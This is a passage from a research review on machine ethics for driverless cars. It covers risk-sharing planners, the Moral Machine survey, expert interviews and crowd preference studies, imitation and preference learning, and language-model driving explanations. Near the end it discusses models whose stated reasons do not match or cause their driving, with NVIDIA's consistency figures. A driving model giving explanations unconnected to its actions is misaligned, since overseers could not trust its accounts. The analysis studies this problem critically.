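In both sets of risk tests, the simulated road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did. This matters most for the behaviour these planners are meant to improve. At one of Tolksdorf and colleagues' T-junctions, the egoistic planner turned before another vehicle arrived. A real driver who saw this would probably brake. The simulation may therefore exaggerate the chance of a crash while leaving out the imposition on a driver who has to brake for someone else's convenience.

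A test with fixed traffic also can't show whether people would take advantage of a car designed to protect them. Geisslinger and colleagues worry that pedestrians will step out in front of cars they know will stop, and their discount for responsibility is partly meant to discourage this. They left the discount out of the test because simulated pedestrians don't respond to anything. People in a real city could learn over months how the cars behave, and a planner that shared risk fairly at first might not do so later.

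The simulated car also had better information than a real car would. Geisslinger and colleagues modelled uncertainty about where other people would go, but not about whether the sensors had identified them correctly. They therefore did not test how the car should respond to a shape that is probably a plastic bag but might be a child. A simulation also includes a resident waving cars past a fallen tree only if a designer has thought of such a person.

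Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a planner does something terrible in one scene out of 10,000, a test of 2,000 randomly chosen scenes has an 82% chance of missing it. Adding hand-made emergencies makes finding such a failure more likely, but only in the kinds of emergency that somebody imagined.

### Whether a car with preset weights is reasoning

Evans and colleagues argue that none of these planners makes ethical decisions, because a computer manipulates symbols whose meaning comes from programmers and users. They imagine a machine that uses a hidden calculation to decide who gets coffee, and turns out to serve young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or gender, but its behavior is discriminatory. On their view, moral agency belongs to the designers, who must correct such behavior.

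*Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024), a doctoral thesis by one of Geisslinger's co-authors, describes much the same work in the opposite terms. According to Poszler, companies have to program these decisions in advance so that the system can explicitly use ethical considerations, and in doing so they create "artificial moral agents".

Part of this is the old disagreement over what "moral agent" means. Whether the car engages in explicit normative reasoning is a narrower question, and it depends on whether the car works out answers that nobody stored in it. The fact that people chose the weights beforehand doesn't settle that question, since a judge who applies a statute that other people wrote is still reasoning.

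A ranked planner reasons about what it ought to do, to a limited extent. Given the scores and the ranking, it works out which duty gives way, even if its designers never considered that particular combination of a cyclist ahead, a bus behind and a narrow lane. It also passes the test of deleting a norm, since the car would overtake the cyclist without the rule about the line. That makes it more than a table of behavioural rules. The case is less clear for a planner that adds up risks, because its weights don't distinguish a prohibition from a strong preference.

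Neither kind of planner can detect when its priorities have produced a bad answer. When the controller stopped behind the parked car, Xiao and colleagues saw that this was probably wrong, even though it fully satisfied their ranking. They knew what lanes and minimum speeds are for, which their eight scores don't capture. They could add rules for parked cars and slow cyclists, but each time a person would first have to notice the problem and decide how much the delay should count.

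## What drivers, experts and the public judge right on the road

Designers who don't know how much a delay should count can ask other people. The answers won't justify a norm by themselves, but they can reveal considerations that the designers missed and rules that most people would accept. Researchers have asked millions of website visitors about crashes, and much smaller groups about ordinary driving.

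### The Moral Machine

In June 2016 researchers opened a website, the Moral Machine, that showed visitors drawings of a driverless car about to kill one of two groups and asked what the car should do. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas varied in nine ways: whether the characters were people or pets, how many there were, their age, gender, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve.

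Visitors most strongly preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the younger characters than the older ones, so the young survived in about three-quarters of those choices. Almost half a million visitors also gave their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and none of these reversed any of the preferences.

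Countries differed more. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Visitors from another group, mostly Latin American countries and places with French ties, had a weaker preference for people over pets. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers.

The German ethics commission's rule that people come before animals matches these preferences, but its ban on choosing by age conflicts with one of the strongest. Awad and colleagues don't think policymakers have to give children priority, but they say those who refuse will have to explain why and will face a backlash when a car sacrifices children.

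### What the dilemmas can settle

The Moral Machine's scenarios specified who was in front of the car and who would die, whereas a real car may be unable to distinguish a child from a plastic bag. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* dismisses arguments from such cases as too contrived to inform engineering or policy. Defenders answer that the cases are artificial on purpose. For example, the version of the trolley problem in a World Economic Forum (2018) article leaves no doubt about whether the trolley could have stopped in time, so people can concentrate on the moral difference between doing harm and allowing it.

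Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, accept that defence. If uncertainty matters, they say, someone can write a dilemma in which pulling the switch has an 80% chance of working. Their own objection concerns how engineers train a car. Suppose a network trained only on ordinary driving gets into ten unavoidable crashes a year and kills three people in each, while a network trained heavily on dilemmas gets into 40 and kills one person in each. The first kills 30 people a year and the second kills 40. A designer who learned from the trolley problem to save as many lives as possible should choose the first, even though it handles every dilemma worse.

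Awad and colleagues argue that people need to agree on what cars should do in dilemmas, however rare they are. A good reply is that rarity matters if preparing for a dilemma makes the car worse at something common. Whether it does depends on how the car works. If the planner uses a ranked list of rules, engineers can swap two emergency rules without retraining anything, so the change may have little effect on ordinary driving.

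LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects to using the survey as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems. A car that scored 95% would agree with the average visitor 95% of the time, which isn't the same as being 95% ethical. LaCroix adds that philosophers design dilemmas to have no clear answer. They change one detail at a time, such as whether the bystander pulls a switch or pushes someone off a bridge, to find out what changes people's reactions and why. Researchers could do the same with the cyclist case by varying the delay from 30 seconds to 20 minutes and asking when people start to favour crossing the line.

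Etienne, in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, calls the whole approach incompatible with moral investigation. Rigley (2022) sets out the reasons in a research summary of the same title. The visitors were disproportionately tech-savvy and reacted without deliberating. Adding up uninformed reactions doesn't produce reasoned knowledge, and people settle such questions by arguing about them, not by voting. Rigley is persuaded by this case against programming cars from the survey, but not by Etienne's further case against developing driverless cars at all.

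Awad and colleagues had a more modest use for public preferences in mind. They wrote that these need not be "the primary arbiter" of policy, but that people won't buy driverless cars, or tolerate them on the road, if they find the cars' ethics repellent. LaCroix points out that some of the same researchers soon proposed a voting-based system for making ethical decisions, which would give public preferences a much larger role. Awad and colleagues are surely right about acceptance, though most people will judge the cars by how they behave on an ordinary street. The literature still concentrates on crashes, as Hölzer notes in reviewing a 2025 book on regulating such dilemmas.

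### Reasons a car should respond to

The cyclist case comes from a Delft University of Technology study of ordinary driving, based on the idea of *meaningful human control*. The idea began in debates about autonomous weapons, where people feared that a machine might kill the wrong person and leave nobody responsible. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned it into a theory in 2018. One of its requirements, the *tracking condition*, is that an automated system should respond to the relevant human reasons, meaning considerations that justify an action rather than motives that merely explain it.

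A car can meet this condition without anyone holding the steering wheel. One could test it by changing a reason and seeing whether the car's behaviour changes too. The car would fail the test if it still crawled behind the cyclist after the road authority had repainted the solid line as a broken one, or after the cyclist had pulled over and waved it past. A car following a table of behavioural rules could pass in every case its designers foresaw, so tracking doesn't by itself require explicit normative reasoning.

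The condition also doesn't determine whose reasons should take priority. The passenger wants to arrive on time, the cyclist wants space, and the road authority wants everyone to stay in lane. One proposal is that the system should respond to the reasons of the people closest to the action unless more distant values, such as those behind the law, override them, but it leaves open when those values take precedence.

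### What 18 experts said

To find out which reasons matter, Suryana and colleagues approached 35 specialists through their own networks and referrals, and interviewed the 18 who agreed. Seven were based in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel. Twelve were academics and six worked in industry. Their fields included motion planning, psychology and ethics, and one specialised in law.

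The interviews opened with broad questions about what a car should consider, including moral factors, when it plans a manoeuvre. The researchers sorted the answers into 13 categories.

| Category of reason | Something an expert wanted |
|---|---|
| Regulatory compliance | Log any red light the car runs |
| Social legitimacy | Drive courteously and don't appear threatening |
| Environmental responsibility | Keep traffic flowing smoothly to save fuel |
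| Fairness and equality | Give pedestrians as much consideration as people in cars |
| Efficiency and trip optimisation | Avoid needless stops that hold others up |
| User and public acceptance | Drive in a way that makes passengers feel safe |
| Cultural and norm adaptation | Follow local customs about who yields |
| Risk minimisation and safety assurance | Leave extra room where something blocks the view |
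| Human interaction management | Slow down visibly to show a pedestrian that the car is yielding |
| Comfort and user experience | Avoid harsh braking |
| Continuous vehicle control | Keep monitoring the road on quiet stretches |
| Driver and system vigilance | Don't rely on a human supervisor staying alert |
| Control transition | Warn a driver in good time before handing over |

The last two categories matter mainly in cars where a person may have to take over, which leaves 11 for a driverless car.

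The researchers also placed the reasons on four levels. *Normative* reasons are broad principles and laws, *strategic* ones concern the whole trip, *tactical* ones concern manoeuvres around other people, and *operational* ones concern moment-to-moment control. One category can appear on several levels. Legal compliance, for instance, involves lawmakers who set the rules, road users who expect the car to drive like a law-abiding driver, and engineers who make it log red-light violations.

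Designers could use the list to check a code for omissions. But none of the categories covers a car's duties after a crash or towards a passenger who falls ill, perhaps because the questions were about planning manoeuvres. The list also doesn't rank its topics. One American safety consultant, putting safety first in both cases, wanted cars to obey the law at roundabouts even where local drivers ignore it, but to match the speed of traffic when keeping to the posted limit would be more dangerous.

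### The experts and the cyclist

The experts then watched a video of the cyclist case. Suryana and colleagues asked them what the road users *would* do next, and why. Some also volunteered what the car *should* do. Only the legal specialist said that it should stay behind the cyclist. The paper cites six others for the view that it should overtake, even across the double yellow line. This was not a vote of six to one, because nobody had put the question to the rest. (One of the six also appears later in the paper as an advocate of strict rule-following on principle.)

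The experts who wanted the car to overtake mostly talked about people other than the passenger. They said a car that stays behind a bicycle makes the cyclist uncomfortable, frustrates the drivers behind, disrupts traffic and increases emissions, and that the frustration could cause danger. One expert cited safety as a reason to follow the bicycle, because overtaking is risky, while another cited it as a reason to overtake, because holding up traffic is also risky.

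Many of the predictions depended on the car having a driver. Five experts expected the person in the car to take over and pass the cyclist, sometimes because they assumed that the software would not cross the line. In a driverless taxi whose code forbids the pass, the passenger cannot take over and has to wait.

Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. When following the law strictly gets in the way of legitimate values such as comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should act pragmatically, as long as safety is "fully maintained". Obeying the law remains the default, and any departure must be tightly limited and justified by a more important value.

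In the cyclist case, this suggests that the car may enter the opposite lane to pass if that lane is empty, the cyclist gets enough room and nobody else is put at risk. But entering the opposite lane always adds some risk. A literal reading of "fully maintained" would therefore forbid every such pass, and any looser reading needs a figure for how much risk is acceptable. One of the experts remarked that a car that had to avoid all risk might never move.

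The claim that safety comes first is also the researchers' interpretation of how people talked. Later in the interviews, the researchers asked the experts to rank the interests of the passenger, the cyclist and the road authority, and to rank following, squeezing past and crossing the line, but they left those answers for a future paper.

A sample of 18 is good for discovering common considerations. If 10% of specialists would mention a particular reason, a random sample of 18 has an 85% chance of including at least one who would. If only 2% would mention it, the chance falls to 30%. Such a sample can't show what proportion of experts favours overtaking, especially since the researchers found many of the participants through people they knew. It also can't show what cyclists think.

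### Choosing between two drives

Another method is to show people two ways of driving through the same scene and ask which is better. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) did this for Motional, a driverless-car company, in *The Reasonable Crowd*. They simulated 576 drives through 92 scenes and recruited 65 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each person had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and passed a test with easy comparisons. The participants compared 1,682 pairs of videos, making 40,560 judgements about which video in a pair showed more reasonable driving.

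On 45% of the pairs, more than nine in ten annotators agreed, and on another 11% they split 60–40 or more evenly. The typical annotator agreed with the crowd's overall verdict 84.1% of the time.

Some of the clearest verdicts could become rules. Of 34 annotators, 29 preferred hitting a vehicle to hitting a pedestrian. The animation didn't always make collisions clear, which may explain some of the other five answers. When one car passed close to a pedestrian in the road and another left more room but drove much faster, 33 of 34 preferred the slower car, so a rule about clearance should depend heavily on speed. All 14 annotators who judged another pair thought it overcautious to change lanes just to give someone off the road more space.

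The crowd also rejected a strict ranking of the rules. The company's specialists had written a rulebook in which staying on the correct side of the road outranked leaving room for a vehicle on the right. In one pair, the first car passed far too close to such a vehicle, while the second strayed slightly onto the wrong side. All 14 annotators preferred the second car, although the first ranked higher under the rulebook. Helou and colleagues suggest letting the car ignore breaches of a higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from data.

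Overall, the rulebook matched the crowd on 78.9% of the pairs it could rank. A random forest, a statistical model trained on the judgements themselves, reached 82.3%. But in the pair where 29 of 34 people preferred hitting the vehicle, it ranked hitting the pedestrian as better, an error that matters more than hundreds of small ones but barely affects the average score.

Five years later, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, tried a new ranking on the same judgements. They grouped their rules, ranked the groups and matched the crowd on 80.9% of the pairs. When they chose the best order separately for each scene, always keeping the most critical safety rules on top, the figure rose to 86%. Some improvement was inevitable, because they chose the orders using the same judgements they were trying to match, but even these orders failed to reproduce 14% of the judgements.

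In one of their scenes, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The standard ranking has the car swerve to restore the proper distance, but most annotators wanted it to hold its course because the pedestrians had closed the gap themselves. This suggests that a fixed ranking misses how the same clearance can be acceptable or not depending on who caused it. It is often much harder for a car to get evidence about who created a danger than to measure distance.

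### Newer comparisons and their limits

In most of these studies, researchers choose the cases in advance, which affects how much agreement they find. *DriveCritic* (2025) selected 5,730 pairs of paths in which a rule-based score and a human's preference often diverge. In many of them, the human driver had made less progress than usual for a good reason, such as courtesy. The preferences came from an annotator with more than five years' experience in automated driving research, so they represent informed judgement rather than public opinion.

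*DriveJudge* (2026) then removed pairs from that collection in which neither path was clearly better, such as a car creeping forward and a car standing still. It argues that forcing a choice between two equally good drives only adds noise. This is sensible for testing a scoring method, and an acceptable code can allow both drives. But a high rate of agreement on the remaining pairs is weaker evidence of consensus than it would be if the doubtful pairs had been kept.

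They also had people label single drives as reasonable or unreasonable. People labeled it reasonable to move left over a double yellow line because a truck had stopped ahead, but unreasonable to stay too long in the opposite lane. These labels support an exception to the rule against crossing, with a limit on time in the opposite lane, though somebody would still have to set that limit.

What annotators know about the car matters too. In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026), 21 people compared pairs of drives in seven scenes. They saw only the simplified overhead view that the ranking system used, so that neither they nor the system had extra information. The comparison was meant to check whether the system's rankings seemed reasonable to people, and the paper doesn't present the group as representative of the population.

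*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a study of the human feedback that developers use to train AI systems, showed people one video of a car waiting behind a slow car and another of the same car overtaking legally and getting further in the same time. The researchers designed the pair so that the choice would depend on how much the viewer trusted the car to return to its lane without mishap. Two people who agree on every norm could therefore choose different videos because only one of them thinks the car is a good driver. Someone who rejects the pass today might accept it after a year of riding in such cars. Survey answers about overtaking mix a judgement about what is right with a guess about what the car can do, and a designer needs to separate them.

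### A driving test for common sense

After a person passes a short driving test, society trusts them to behave sensibly in situations the test never covered. De Freitas, Censi and colleagues argue in *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* that driverless cars don't, and probably shouldn't, get the same benefit of the doubt. They want tests of whether a car's ordinary driving shows common sense. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless dilemmas instilling human common sense aboard autonomous vehicles*, their criteria are that the driving should be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable.

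These criteria are closer to daily traffic than a choice between two groups of victims, but they can conflict. A car that never crosses a double yellow line is uniform, predictable and easy to explain, but crossing it to overtake a slow cyclist when the road is clear may be more reasonable and more comfortable for everyone. An examiner would need to know how the criteria rank, or how badly a car can do on one of them and still pass. Video comparisons could help by showing what a group of drivers considers reasonable in a particular scene.

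### Where there is enough agreement for a rule

The studies agree most on a few simple priorities. Visitors to the Moral Machine put people before animals, and Motional's annotators would rather the car hit a vehicle than a pedestrian. There is also some support for letting a car briefly cross a line to get safely past something in its way, if the other lane is clear. Motional's annotators, the people who labelled drives for *DriveJudge* and several of the Delft experts all accepted something like this, though the cases they judged differed and the law may not allow it.

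People agree less when the answer depends on how long a delay lasts, who caused the danger or how much people trust the car. Designers can add some of these features to a rule. For example, they can easily program a limit on the time a car spends in the opposite lane, but it is harder to program a test for whether a pedestrian closed the gap deliberately.

A large sample can make agreement look more general than it is. Suppose 75% of visitors to a website would spare the young, but these visitors are typical of only a tenth of the population, and everyone else is evenly divided. Then 52.5% of the population would spare the young, and another 40 million answers from the same sort of visitor wouldn't correct the error. Awad and colleagues accept that their visitors chose to take part and may not represent their countries, but point out that the differences between countries follow known cultural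 patterns. This suggests that the answers weren't random, but not that they were typical.

Motional's 40,560 judgements likewise came from only 65 people, an average of 624 each. All were experienced North American drivers, and the scenes had no bicycles, traffic lights or stop signs. Their judgement of a slight drift over the centre line is therefore only indirect evidence about the cyclist. The Delft researchers asked their experts to imagine being the cyclist during a pass and to score how well the car considered their safety, but they also left those answers for a later paper. Someone could put the same question to people who cycle to work.

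## Tests of systems that learn norms from data or reason in language

A regular cyclist can tell a considerate pass from a frightening one without being able to state a rule for it. A car that learned from enough judgements like that, or from the behaviour of good drivers, might come to know things about how it ought to drive that nobody had written down.

### Copying drivers

Most learned driving systems begin with *imitation learning*, which trains a neural network to do what a recorded driver did. The chipmaker NVIDIA describes its version in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper on a driving model of the same name. The training works roughly like this:

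1. Cars record what their cameras see and how they move. NVIDIA collected 80,000 hours of driving in more than 1,700 cities.
2. Engineers cut the recordings into samples, each with two seconds of past and six seconds of future.
3. The network receives the past and predicts the car's path over the next six seconds.
4. The training software compares this path with the recorded one, adjusts the network to shrink the difference, and moves on to the next sample.

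The recordings include customs that are not written in any law. Where drivers pull out of side streets without waiting for a gap, the recordings also show other drivers making room for them, so a network can learn to do both. It can also learn courtesies, such as holding back to let a bus rejoin the traffic.

A network trained on recordings of human drivers also learns their bad habits, because nothing in the recordings marks a full stop as required or a rolling stop as an offence. Suppose that at one kind of stop sign, six drivers in ten roll through at 2 metres per second and the other four stop. A network trained to predict a single speed with the least squared error will predict the average, 1.2 metres per second, which none of the drivers chose. A network that can produce several different paths for one scene, as Alpamayo-R1 can, will tend to roll through about six times in ten. Networks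 learn to speed in the same way.

When NVIDIA's annotators label clips by hand, they discard the ones that show illegal or unsafe driving. This helps, but people, rather than the data, are then supplying the norm. If they apply the filter strictly, they will also discard clips of drivers who cross a double yellow line to pass a cyclist safely, and the network will be trained on few examples of justified rule-breaking.

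Rare duties have the opposite problem, since the data contain too few examples of them. Suppose drivers meet a funeral procession once in 2,000 hours. NVIDIA's 80,000 hours would then contain 40 processions among 36 million eight-second samples. If the network's path were wrong by 10 metres in all 40, its average error would rise by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Some duties, such as those a driver has after knocking someone down, would hardly appear unless the recorded drivers had knocked people down.

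Engineers can correct the balance by choosing which clips to train on. For one stage of training, NVIDIA selected clips from 16 types of scene, including speed bumps, roadworks and pedestrians waiting to cross, and balanced the number of clips across types. But people had to choose those types, and the list doesn't include funerals, sick passengers or the minutes after a crash.

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which presents a small, openly published driving model, identifies another difficulty, the *copycat problem*. A car usually keeps doing what it was just doing, so a network can score well by extending the car's recent motion. A network that does this would stay behind the cyclist because it was already there, regardless of the lines on the road.

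After imitation training, NVIDIA uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out paths and receives a score for each. The part of the score that concerns the path measures how far it strays from the recorded driver's path, whether it causes a collision, and how jerky it is, but not whether it obeys traffic law.

### The case for adding written norms

In *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024) argue that learning from data isn't enough to make a car act on a society's values. Engineers can't easily remove a bad example's influence from a trained network without disturbing what the network learned from other examples. If the car then injures someone, nobody can explain the decision in court or be sure the problem has been fixed. A network with no explicit goals may also put efficiency ahead of safety without anyone noticing.

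They would keep neural networks for recognising objects and predicting movement, and add a symbolic layer on top. This layer would contain an explicit model of the road, plan the car's path, and apply an ethical goal function like the one Reed and colleagues proposed. Developers would be responsible for how well the car solves problems, and regulators could inspect its values separately.

Their example of a purely learned system is GAIA-1, which the driving-software company Wayve trained on 4,700 hours of London driving. It is an odd example because, by their own description, GAIA-1 takes video, text and actions and generates the video that would come next. Predicting what a street will look like is a factual task that is useful for planning, but a system could do it perfectly without any view about how it should drive there.

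Gros and colleagues acknowledge that symbolic systems are poor at interpreting images. Experts also have to write the rules by hand, which is slow and prone to error, and the number of possible inferences can grow too fast for a computer to search. These problems are reasons to combine the two methods, as Gros and colleagues recommend.

The usual reply is that learned systems can handle situations nobody wrote a rule for. A symbolic layer can't weigh the signals of the resident by the fallen tree if nobody created a category for such a person, whereas a network that goes straight from images to a path does receive the image of the waving arm. But the network has no rules that anyone could inspect to find out whether it uses that image well.

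Gros and colleagues point out that learned systems also need a goal function, because training has to optimise something. In this respect the two sides are closer than they seem. In imitation learning, the function rewards the system for driving like recorded drivers. Somebody wrote that function, and it is a kind of norm, though few people would defend it as an ethical principle.

### Learning from human verdicts

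If copying what drivers do teaches the wrong norms, engineers can train on what people approve of instead. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues tried this in *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) for crashes that braking can't prevent. In those cases, their system takes over from the ordinary driving software and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

It represents each situation as 40 numbers, including the car's speed, how many passengers it has, and how many pedestrians are in each of the three directions. A small network, the policy, turns these numbers into a choice. A second network estimates how well things are likely to go from that situation, which makes training more stable. A third, the reward model, scores each choice.

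The reward model learns from human preferences. People see two outcomes, A and B, and pick the more ethical one. The model gives them scores a and b, and training adjusts the scores so that this formula matches people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A scores 2 points more than B, it predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. The policy then learns to make choices that score well. In this study, the learned score counted for 70% of the policy's reward, and hand-written safety terms made up the rest.

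Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing, and gave each one a correct answer under each of two theories. The "utilitarian" answer was the direction with the fewest pedestrian casualties, which was left in 100 scenarios, straight ahead in 60 and right in 40. The "Kantian" answer was always to stay on course. The human preferences came from two people at a college who had never studied ethical theory.

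The Kantian version learned to stay on course every time. The utilitarian version answered 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%) correctly. When Mbrice and colleagues removed the human feedback and trained the utilitarian version on a purpose-written reward, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the theories differ in how easily a machine can learn them under human supervision. In their view, the two raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and the system learned "human ethics as humans practice it".

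The results don't show that Kantian ethics is easier to learn than Bentham's. The Kantian version gave the same answer 200 times, so it learned a constant, and Mbrice and colleagues themselves call it a check that their software works. The answer also doesn't fit Kantian ethics well. It keeps the car heading towards five people when the lane to its left is empty, although the paper's own formula for Kantian ethics penalises swerving only when the swerve hits somebody.

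The utilitarian task was also easy. The system's inputs included the number of pedestrians in each direction, so a one-line program that picked the smallest number would have been right nearly every time. A program that always swerved left would have been right in half of the 200 scenarios, but the version with human feedback never swerved left.

This probably happened because the reward model fitted the quirks of a small sample. The paper's training curves support this, since the reward model's score levelled off while the true results kept getting worse. Self-sacrifice is a poor explanation, because the correct answers counted only pedestrians, so a car that sacrificed its passengers to spare them would have been marked correct. A reluctance to redirect harm doesn't explain the result either, because the system was still willing to swerve right.

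Even with thousands of raters, engineers would learn from this method only what people prefer. Knowing how far those preferences differ from each theory would still be useful, but researchers would need to publish how often the raters departed from each one. They should also let the car brake, which this system could not do.

### Driving models that put reasons into words

Alpamayo-R1 generates a short explanation, which NVIDIA calls a *Chain of Causation*, before it chooses a path. To train the model to do this, NVIDIA labelled 700,000 video segments, about a tenth of them by hand and most of the rest with general-purpose models such as GPT-5. Each label combines a decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lanes, with the features of the scene that led to it.

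The explanations seem to improve the car's driving, though the evidence is uneven. In difficult recorded scenes, the best of the model's six predicted paths was on average 0.87 metres from the real one, compared with 0.99 metres for a version trained to output only paths. In 75 hard simulated scenes, the model left the road in 11% of runs, compared with 17% for the paths-only version. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, but the margins of error were two to three percentage points, so that difference could easily be due to chance. The distance driven between incidents that were the car's fault barely changed.

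Such scores may not require a large model that reasons in words. KE:SAI reports that its camera-only model, which has 68 million parameters and was trained in less than a day, outperformed both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in the same simulator. The smallest version of Alpamayo-R1 has about 500 million parameters.

NVIDIA has since released larger and smaller successors. According to TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company opened Alpamayo 2 Super to commercial use in August 2026, so carmakers can adapt it and sell the result. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge in November, which is small enough to run on a car's own computer. It turns a camera image into a path in 160 to 190 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels about two and a half metres. Reinforcement learning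 in simulation improved its driving score by 48.9% over the best version trained without it.

To save time, Alpamayo 2 Edge generates an explanation only when it needs one. This leaves no explanation to examine on stretches the model classifies as routine, which might well include following a bicycle at a steady 10 mph.

Most of these explanations are causal, connecting something in the scene to something the car does. NVIDIA's labelling scheme even discourages appeals to norms, since *Alpamayo-R1* lists "due to traffic rules" among the superficial reasons that spoil older datasets. Annotators must also prefer the immediate cause, so if a car stops behind another car at a red light, the label should mention the stopped car, not the light.

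This makes sense for training, because "traffic rules" could explain almost any manoeuvre. It also resembles how people talk. In *X-Blocks*, Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted human explanations of driving into 32 kinds of situation. They note that drivers routinely justify their actions by pointing to things like traffic flow, road layout, pedestrians and weather. Someone who says "I stopped because the light was red" gives a cause and expects the listener to infer the law.

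When norms conflict, the listener can't fill in what an explanation leaves out. In NVIDIA's scheme, an explanation for staying behind the cyclist might be "follow the cyclist because the lane line is solid". That leaves out why a solid line should outweigh a 20-minute delay, and whether an exception applies to slow bicycles. The annotators couldn't cite the delay anyway, because they may use only evidence from the previous two seconds.

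Waymo's published design also handles causes and norms separately, with one component interpreting unusual scenes and another layer checking paths against traffic law.

### Confucian advice for motorway driving

Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) deliberately put values into the explanations in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*. They had a language model extract keywords from 131 Confucian classics, then reduced the 40 most promising to ten principles, including benevolence, propriety, moderation and empathy. They chose 135 simulated motorway scenes and had a model write which principles applied to each, how to reason from them and what to do. An author with a doctorate in Chinese philosophy corrected the results.

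While driving, the system looks up the three stored scenes whose traffic is most similar to the current scene, judging by where the other vehicles are and where they will be in one second. A general-purpose language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads these examples and a description of the current scene, writes out its reasoning, and picks one of five actions: speed up, slow down, change lanes to the left, change lanes to the right, or carry on.

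Bi and colleagues did 200 runs at each of three levels of traffic and compared their system with versions that used other kinds of guidance. A run counted as a success if the car made 30 decisions without a collision.

| Guidance | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian cases | 93% | 86% | 72% |
| Same scenes, no philosophy | 85.5% | 77% | 67% |
| Same method with safety rules | 88% | 72% | 44% |
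| Cases plus an instruction to be cautious | 93% | 76% | 55% |
| No stored cases | 84% | 70% | 57% |

The philosophy seems to have made some difference. Without it, the car did 7.5 and 9 percentage points worse in light and medium traffic, which is more than chance would usually produce with 200 runs each. The 5-point gap in heavy traffic could easily be chance. The Confucian car also changed lanes less often and drove more slowly relative to the traffic around it. There was more to its driving than caution, because the version with the cautious instruction drove far more slowly than the Confucian car and crashed more often in medium and heavy traffic.

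It is less clear that Confucian *values* were responsible. In heavy traffic, the version with safety rules did worse than the version with no stored cases (44% against 57%). Ordinary safety advice shouldn't make a car crash more often, so the wording of the examples probably matters in ways that have little to do with ethics. A fairer test would compare several sets of values, each with examples that an expert had revised with equal care.

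The published sample of the system's reasoning raises the same doubt. In it, the car ahead is 43 metres away and braking gently, and the nearest car in the left lane is only 4 metres ahead. The model chooses to stay in its lane. Its explanation cites wisdom, propriety, moderation, empathy, righteousness and benevolence, but the distances alone would justify the choice.

Bi and colleagues also used an independent tool to score 40 of the system's explanations, and it rated their conformity with Confucian values at 4.4 out of 5. But the model had been instructed to reason from those values, so a high score is weak evidence that it drives by them. Avoiding collisions on a motorway is also a narrow test of ethics, since it involves no pedestrians or solid lines, and the only people to be courteous to are other drivers.

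The system did show some ability to handle situations it hadn't been prepared for. With the same 135 cases, all from straight motorways, it succeeded at merging from a slip road 14 percentage points more often than a rival system.

### Whether the stated reason moved the car

A driving model can produce a good explanation that has nothing to do with its path. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues worried about this kind of "rationalisation engine", and NVIDIA's training results include a small example. At first, an automated judge scored Alpamayo-R1's explanations 3.1 out of 5, and the model's path matched its explanation 62% of the time. After training that rewarded only good explanations, the score rose to 4.5, but the match fell to 53%. NVIDIA then added a reward for consistency, which raised the match to 85%.

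Consistency is weaker than *faithfulness*, which requires that the stated reason helped produce the action. If a passenger announced every turn just as the driver made it, the announcements would be consistent with the driving but would not affect it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) defines the strictest form of faithfulness, in which what the model sees can influence the car's path only through the stated reasoning.

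In Alpamayo, by contrast, the part that generates the path draws on the camera images, the car's recent motion and the written reasoning together, according to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026). It can therefore generate a path from the images without using the reasoning.

One way to test the connection is to ask the model about causes and compare its answers with its driving. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,285 questions about real street scenes. Suppose a car is driving through a green light, with a pedestrian standing by the crossing and a van parked at the side. The car is moving because the light is green, the pedestrian would matter only if they stepped out, and the van doesn't matter. The questions test whether a model can distinguish these three roles and predict what would change if the light turned red.

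The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly. Random guessing would score about 46%, given the mix of yes-or-no and four-option questions, and four models scored lower. Training a general model to drive made it worse at these questions, by 2 to 34 percentage points. The models that answered well were no better at choosing a suitable path when the scene changed. Many models either overreacted or drove as if nothing had changed.

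The same gap would limit what anyone could learn by giving a language model the Moral Machine's dilemmas. If the model answered that a car should spare the pedestrians, that would show only how it answers such questions, and a car using the same model might still steer into them.

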